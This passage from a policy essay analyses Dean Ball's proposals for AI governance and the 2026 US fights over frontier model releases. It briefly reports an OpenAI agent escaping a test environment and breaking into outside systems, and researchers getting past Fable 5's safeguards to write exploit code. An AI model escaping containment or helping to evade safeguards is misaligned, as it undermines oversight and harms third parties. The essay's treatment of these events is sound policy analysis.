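- Society saves 0.001 × $50 trillion = $50 billion in expectation, five times the cost.
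- A firm with $1 trillion in assets saves only 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion, a tenth of the cost.

The firm would need assets of $10 trillion before the precaution paid for itself. Strict liability would not solve this, because the limit is the firm's wealth, not the legal standard. Insurance would solve it only if insurers could pay out tens of trillions. Ball called this "the canonical argument for regulation" and accepted that there is a good case for government action on very unlikely catastrophes. Liability, which he likes for its flexibility, therefore works worst on the dangers he considers most suitable for government action.

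Liability can also deter too much. Ball blames it in part for the collapse of American vaccine manufacturing in the 1970s, when companies had to pay for side effects but captured only some of the benefits. He had applied this reasoning to AI in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he wrote before joining the government. He argues that nobody sues the telephone company when a fraudster makes a call, and that AI will be at least as basic to the economy as telephones. Lawyers also tend to sue the richest company involved, whether or not it is most to blame. Only about half the money awarded reaches the victims, and so few cases go to trial that courts set little precedent.

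The paper concludes that tort liability is "ill-suited" to governing frontier development, which is hard to reconcile with his praise of the courts in the interview. The two positions are most consistent if he regards liability as a stopgap, as the paper's purpose was to propose a replacement for it.

### Private supervisors

Ball proposes private governance instead, which he compares to bank supervision. A bank examiner can issue a "matter requiring attention", a warning about something that breaks no rule but could get out of hand, and then return in six months to see what the bank has done. Ball imagines several private bodies with government charters supervising frontier developers in this way, with help from AI. He told Wiblin that he was about 65 to 70% happy with the underlying idea.

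Bank supervision is deliberately secret, partly because news of a bank's weakness can make the weakness worse. The same may be true of a flaw in an AI model. But secrecy is in some tension with Ball's case for transparency, because outsiders could not tell a strict supervisor from a lax one.

The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They described it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Government sets the required outcomes, and licensed private regulators compete to sell their services to AI companies. The regulators can compete on price and method but not on how well they protect the public, because they keep their licences only if they achieve those outcomes. Hadfield's example is a rule that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to develop a bioweapon than existing tools do. The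 private regulator would work out how to test for that.

Hadfield and Clark later added a democratic argument in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments leave much of the detail of AI policy to private standards bodies, even on questions such as what counts as bias. Most experts on these bodies' committees work for companies that will adopt the standards, and the public often has to pay to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on 14 AI standards, under a licence that forbade sharing them. They want governments to decide how much risk is acceptable and private firms to find the best way to meet that target.

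Ball changed this design in two important ways. Hadfield would make supervision compulsory, but Ball would let companies opt in. Those that meet a private body's standards and pass its yearly audits gain protection from tort lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. They lose this protection if they are reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It never covers harm from a company's own use of its models, for example if one escapes during testing. Ball also would not have the government set measurable outcomes at the start, although legislators could add them once they had better data.

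The obvious objection to the protection is that people harmed by a certified developer's ordinary negligence could no longer sue it. If that negligence helped a terrorist, the victims might be able to sue only the terrorist, which is the remedy Ball ridiculed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that protecting auditors too generously could create a similar gap, in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable.

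Ball's paper describes weaker versions of the protection. One would end above a set level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. In another, a certificate would only create a presumption of reasonable care, which victims could try to rebut. Ball prefers full protection because it gives companies the strongest reason to join. But he doesn't mention that, for a very large firm, the limit would preserve most of the incentive to avoid harm that full protection removes. Liability is most useful for harms big enough to worry a company but small enough for it to pay for. For a firm with $1 trillion in assets, nearly all of that range lies above $500 million.

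The second danger is that developers will choose whichever supervisor is most lenient. Ball's safeguard is a collective penalty. If government revokes a supervisor's licence for negligence, every company it certified loses its protection, so careful companies have a reason to avoid a supervisor known to be lax. He admits this is a blunt instrument. A government might hesitate to use it, as it hesitates to let a large bank fail, because there are only a few frontier developers and one decision could expose half of them to lawsuits.

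Hadfield argues that private supervisors have reason not to be lenient, because one that fails to achieve the required outcomes could lose its whole business. She thinks they are probably no easier to capture than public supervisors, but she accepts that everything depends on government's ability to oversee them. Officials could compare accident rates for self-driving cars, but they would have no such record for catastrophes, because a strict supervisor and a lax one may both go ten years without a pandemic. Ball's version is more exposed to this problem because it begins without required outcomes.

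Early experience suggests that independence will be hard to achieve. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report that frontier developers still largely decide who tests their models, who pays and what becomes public. Their paper, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, uses the newer name for such supervisors. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, but tensions soon arose over publishing the findings. That same month, California passed a law that lets organisations earn official status as verifiers, but it doesn't require any developer to hire one.

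Kalkar and colleagues also disagree with Ball about what a supervisor should certify. They would tie each finding to a specific version and use of a system, because the risks change with both. The same model might need an independent check when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when someone uses it to draft emails. Ball would certify the whole company. His certificate could take account of poor security at a developer's offices, which a test of one product would miss, but it could not show whether a model was safe for a hospital's patients.

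### Which companies to cover

Compulsory rules, including transparency rules, must also define whom they cover. SB 1047 and SB 53 both use a compute threshold for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball argued against the threshold both times and expects such thresholds to "age really poorly".

His best evidence is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute its improvement to new training methods and the time it spent working on each question, rather than to a much larger training run. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. They add that training compute is becoming harder to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, the production of artificial training data and any learning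 after release, and each state might decide differently.

They would apply the rules to companies instead, an approach called entity-based regulation. Their sample law applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Small companies would be exempt, and large ones already track research spending because they can deduct it from their taxes. Regulating companies could also let the law deal with dangers that don't come from any single model, such as the theft of a secret algorithm or sabotage by an employee. Ball compares AI developers to banks rather than drug companies, because a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its management fails, while a pill stays the same after it leaves the factory.

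Ball and Ramakrishnan also prefer this to regulating particular uses of AI. They argue that a Texas bill, HB 1709, could have required an employer to write an impact assessment just for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the ad.

A company might try to avoid the spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts already know how to see past such arrangements, and they would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. Classification could be a bigger problem, because tax records show total research spending, and a company with many businesses would have some freedom to decide how much of it counted as general AI. Rising budgets will also push companies far from the frontier above $1 billion, although legislators can change a dollar figure more easily than a definition of training compute.

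The most serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the leading companies would still need special rules in that case. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for everyone else.

Compute thresholds are easier to defend as a first filter. In 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues proposed registering models larger than GPT-4, the largest then available. They chose that line because government knew nothing about larger models, and they did not claim that danger began there. A rough measure is good enough for registration, since the developer of a harmless model would only have to disclose some information. Before training starts, developers can also estimate how much computing power they will use, whereas a model's abilities are hardest to judge during training. A compute threshold would also cover a company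 that trained one enormous model on a research budget below $1 billion.

It would still miss models like o1-mini, so it is a poor basis for strict duties on its own. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a sensible intermediate step could be a law that applies to a company once it does one large training run, and then covers all of its risky activities. This leaves much less to disagree about than Ball's comments to Wiblin suggest.

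### Layers of biosecurity

Ball's plan for biological threats relies on several imperfect defences. He recalled that White House officials often started from the view that there are no 100% solutions, only a series of 95% ones.

The first layer is the AI model. Developers would train it to refuse dangerous requests, and they would monitor its use and contact the police quickly when necessary. Companies that make DNA to order would screen the sequences for possible pathogens and check who their customers are. Ball worked on updating the federal framework for this screening while in government. He compares the customer checks to fraud detection at Stripe, a payments company, which combines many signals and asks for more verification when they are inconclusive. If an attack gets past all of this, routine genetic sequencing could detect the outbreak, cleaner indoor air could slow it and factories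 could quickly produce a vaccine designed for the pathogen.

If model safeguards, customer checks and DNA screening each stopped 80% of attempts, and their failures were unrelated, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of attempts would get through. These numbers are invented too, and real failures may well be related, for example if a government neglects all its defences at once. Even 0.8% is alarming when a single success could kill millions, so the plan also needs detection and vaccines.

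Open models weaken the first layer, because users can remove the safeguards and developers can't monitor how the models are used. Wiblin suggested training a large model to refuse questions about advanced virology, then using its answers to train a smaller model and releasing only the smaller one, which would never have learned the dangerous material. Ball thought this kind of approach was more plausible for biology than for hacking, but he wasn't sure it would work at scale. He would ask open developers to adopt inexpensive safety practices and expect most of them to comply. He would rely on intelligence agencies to deal with the malicious few, because guaranteeing that they were stopped would require massive intrusion into private life.

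This plan requires more from government than anything else on his list. AI developers may take precautions to avoid lawsuits, but nobody can sue a company for failing to watch for new diseases. Governments would have to pay for much of the surveillance and vaccine capacity, and Ball suggested that the US might one day pass an indoor clean air act. These measures fit his selection rule unusually well because they would also save lives in a natural epidemic.

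## When the waiting should end: from California's SB 53 to a federal law

Ball has moved towards binding rules twice. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in 2025 he backed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, partly because of a new AI model. In June 2026 he called for a federal law, mainly in response to how the government had begun to treat new models.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan before training, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and be able to shut their models down. From January 2026, they would also have needed a yearly audit by an outside firm. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

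SB 53 is much lighter. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may not punish whistleblowers. The law doesn't require audits or a shutdown switch. It fines developers up to $1 million for breaking these rules, but not for harm their models cause.

Ball first wrote about SB 1047 in February 2024, the day after its text appeared, in a piece titled "California's effort to strangle AI". He told 80,000 Hours that amendments brought him closer to supporting the bill, and that by the end he could see a plausible case for it. He remained moderately opposed because the liability rules seemed premature to him, he disliked the compute threshold, and he was less sure than the bill's supporters about what the catastrophic risks were.

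Then OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Ball tried it and concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, was close. He now thinks he was a little too optimistic about the training method. He also came to an understanding with the people behind SB 1047, and says their conversations helped change his mind.

It is hard to say how much the model mattered. OpenAI released it on 12 September 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, so Ball had his new evidence while the old bill was still pending. By the time he backed SB 53, its sponsor had dropped the liability rules but kept a compute threshold. The episode suggests that Ball will accept a light rule once a danger looks close, but it is poor evidence of what would make him accept a strict one.

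Ball told Wiblin that "we didn't lose that much" by waiting, because there had been no catastrophe that SB 1047 would have prevented. That was true, but it proves little. If the bill would have averted a disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year, we should still expect 98% of years to pass without one.

A better measure is which safeguards arrived late. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, so California lost about a year of compulsory safety plans. It lost more on audits. Under SB 1047, outside auditors would have started work at frontier developers in 2026. In July of that year, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test. Nobody can know whether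 an auditor would have objected, and the break-in was not a catastrophe. The White House has now told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

Ball can also point to a gain, since SB 53 passed with little fuss, whereas reporters in Germany and Japan had called him about the fight over SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar transparency rules, which he praised in his June interview with Cognitive Revolution. A modest law that other states copy may do more good than a stronger one that stays controversial, though nobody can test whether those states would have copied SB 1047.

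### The government starts to block models

Ball was alarmed by the government's treatment of an AI company before it held back any model. Early in 2026 the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, demanded that Anthropic lift its restrictions on military use of its models, including their use in autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that can cut a firm off from defence work. According to a digest of his March interview on TBPN, Ball believed that threatening a company's existence over a contract dispute violates basic principles of American government. He later told Cognitive Revolution that he would have resigned over it had he still been in the administration.

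In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift that followed in the White House, where officials had dismissed the national security risks for months. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the delay followed calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

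That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of hacking ability and design a voluntary access scheme. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered". Developers in the scheme would give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Under one clause, nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing.

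The sixty days would have ended on 1 August, but the government acted in June. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received an order under export control powers to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The government did not ban Americans from using Fable, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

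The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) counters that every model it tested could write the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it also reports that government testers found the safeguards extremely strong. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

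On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, about 20 according to Quartz (2026), and told officials who they were. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to making this kind of process the long-term default. The Commerce Department approved a wider launch after its testing centre, CAISI, ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July. The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that there were still no binding standards for such releases.

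### What Ball proposed

Ball published *What Should Be Done* (2026), a 35-point essay, on the day OpenAI announced its restricted launch. He argued that the executive order, despite its wording, had created "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", meaning that a model needed government approval before release although no law required it. He thought nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence.

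The documents support his account of the result more than his account of the mechanism. The Fable directive relied on export controls, a power separate from the June order, and the government only asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so officials could have done both without the order. But OpenAI had just watched its rival lose a product overnight and would not have found the request easy to refuse.

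Part of his complaint was economic. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he argued that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and that each week of delay shortens this period. Assuming the period lasts four months, Fable's 19-day delay took up about 16% of it and GPT-5.6's 13-day delay about 11%. These figures overstate the loss if the government delays every leading company equally, because the period then starts later but need not become shorter. They are more accurate when the government delays one company while its rivals carry on.

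Ball's larger complaint was that the government had overcorrected. According to *The Once And Future Fable #5* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that officials had long insisted AI would never pose catastrophic risks, so they had no plan when it did and now said no by default. Ball accepted that the security problems were real, but he thought society could learn to handle powerful models only by releasing them widely, perhaps with overcautious safeguards at first. He also thought restricted access was incompatible with a democratic republic. He had told Cognitive Revolution that he feared a future in which intelligence agencies test models unknown to the public against secret standards.

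In place of these approvals, Ball wanted a federal law that built on the safety plans companies already publish under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Private auditors under government supervision would check whether companies followed their plans, both internally and in the products they sold. He cared about the internal checks because he expected companies to make their most important decisions before any public release, when they use new models to build better ones. Security agencies would still run their own tests. He said the Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, came very close to this.

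Ball still wanted to regulate companies rather than individual models and to leave technical details to private bodies, but he now wanted Congress to act. Mowshowitz thought the plan was a reasonable first step but called it the least the government could do. He also expected the White House to relent soon, and within two weeks it had released both companies' models.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic instead asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a power to block dangerous systems that month, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Ball's auditors might make a company more careful all year round, but they are a slow way to stop a particular model about to go on sale.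 A power to block can do that, but Ball thought officials had just misused that power.

Ball's proposal for private auditors also faces a practical objection. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar federal blueprint, noted that the assessor industry barely exists. It argued that government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to check.

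Ball answers that government testers can't be independent of politics. At the end of June, the Supreme Court ruled that a president may dismiss the heads of most regulatory agencies at will. Ball agreed with the ruling and saw it as a reason for private governance. But officials who answer to the president would still supervise the private bodies, so a White House that wanted to punish a company could pressure its auditor.

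### Lock-in or a gap

The events of June 2026 can be read as supporting Ball. He had warned that governments acting in haste would commit themselves to bad rules, and the administration hastily improvised a system with no published criteria. That system has lasted, and by December a Senate bill proposed to legally require approval before release, which would largely write the administration's practice into law.

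The other reading counts against Ball. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so alarmed officials used a power that took effect immediately and didn't require them to publish a standard. Ball had told Wiblin that a democratic government is supposed to react. The government's first serious reaction was a letter, sent late on a Friday, that shut off a product for everyone. The danger didn't surprise Ball, who told Cognitive Revolution that he had publicly predicted models with frightening hacking abilities for late 2025 or early 2026. That prediction was a good reason to want procedures ready beforehand, which is what Wiblin had argued for.

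Ball can fairly reply that he never said the day would not come, and that an earlier law might have changed little. SB 53 was in force throughout and did not protect anyone from the export order. A federal transparency law would have left the president's export powers intact unless Congress had also limited them.

More testers and an agreed scale for the severity of safeguard failures would have been useful whatever form AI took, and neither would have tied lawmakers to a particular design. But Ball himself complained that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the Fable affair, and Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google started drafting a common scale only after a safeguard failure had taken a product off the market. The two readings are therefore compatible, because this lack of preparation made a crude approval system more likely, and that system is now becoming hard to undo.

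### His new employer

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI. He also said that Fable's users had seen their AI become "dumber in the last week", which dates the interview to about a week after the ban. He had therefore almost certainly accepted the job before he published an essay on what delayed releases cost AI companies. He now leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, which advises the company's leaders on policy six to twelve months ahead. In August, the watchdog group Revolving Door Project included him in its list *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

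An obvious objection is that Ball's views now serve his employer, OpenAI. He replies that frontier developers have become a new centre of political and economic power, and that he could no longer think clearly about them from outside. He says he keeps an independent voice in his public writing, and OpenAI did not ask to see the interview before it came out. A separate department does the lobbying.

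His record partly supports him, since he argued for private auditors and for regulating companies instead of models before he took the job. He also sounds friendlier to state laws than his employer does. He calls the states laboratories, but Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president helps fund a political group that wants Congress to override their AI laws. In September, OpenAI reportedly asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). That request goes further towards checks on individual models than Ball's essay did.

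Consistency doesn't settle the question, however. A company can hire someone because his opinions already suit it, and readers can't see which criticisms he decides not to publish. Ball also had ties to the people who might do the auditing. *Biography*, the profile on his website, lists a fellowship at Fathom and advisory roles at METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Mowshowitz's summary of the essay names all three among the groups that could support the new system. Outside critics therefore deserve more weight than Ball on whether private auditors would be strict enough, though none of this makes the proposal wrong.

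### The backlash and the bills

Ball expected a populist backlash against AI, and by September 2026 there was one in Congress. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Ball had also told Wiblin that people who fear AI catastrophe are more at home on the right, and that progressive critics of technology companies would never believe in very powerful AI. That view has held up less well. On 16 September, a coalition including Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action, as well as the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders about "plausibly existential risks to humanity" in a letter that ARI (2026) published.

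Like Ball, the signatories wanted compulsory independent audits. But they insisted that government, not companies, set the safety standards, which conflicts with his plan to start from the companies' own documents. They also wanted Congress to leave stronger state laws alone. Bullock had made a similar point in July about the Great American AI Act. He considered it the best federal framework so far but still worse than nothing as written, because it would override too many state laws. The override would last three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

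Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of their draft into the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, but it made little progress. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Anthropic then circulated its own bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was.

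By early December there were three serious federal proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
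| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

FRONTIER is closest to Ball's essay. MONITOR would make permanent the kind of licensing he objected to in June. The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with the problem he considers most important, because it covers models before companies use them internally and could stop those companies from fully automating their research. But it would give this oversight to government staff, whom Ball trusts less than private auditors.

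Federal proposals have become more demanding since the summer. In June, the Obernolte and Trahan draft was the most serious one Ball could point to. Six months later, its successor is the least demanding of the three. The summer's incidents probably did more to cause this than the delay itself, but they weaken the hope that waiting leads to lighter, better-judged rules. Legislators now have more evidence, but they are also responding to alarm.

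Even the strictest bill, the SAFE AI Act, would mostly take effect 18 months after it passed, so in mid-2028 at the earliest, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The White House deadline for hiring outside auditors is the end of this month, so companies may have to adopt a central part of Ball's plan because the president's officials demanded it, before Congress has voted on any of the bills.
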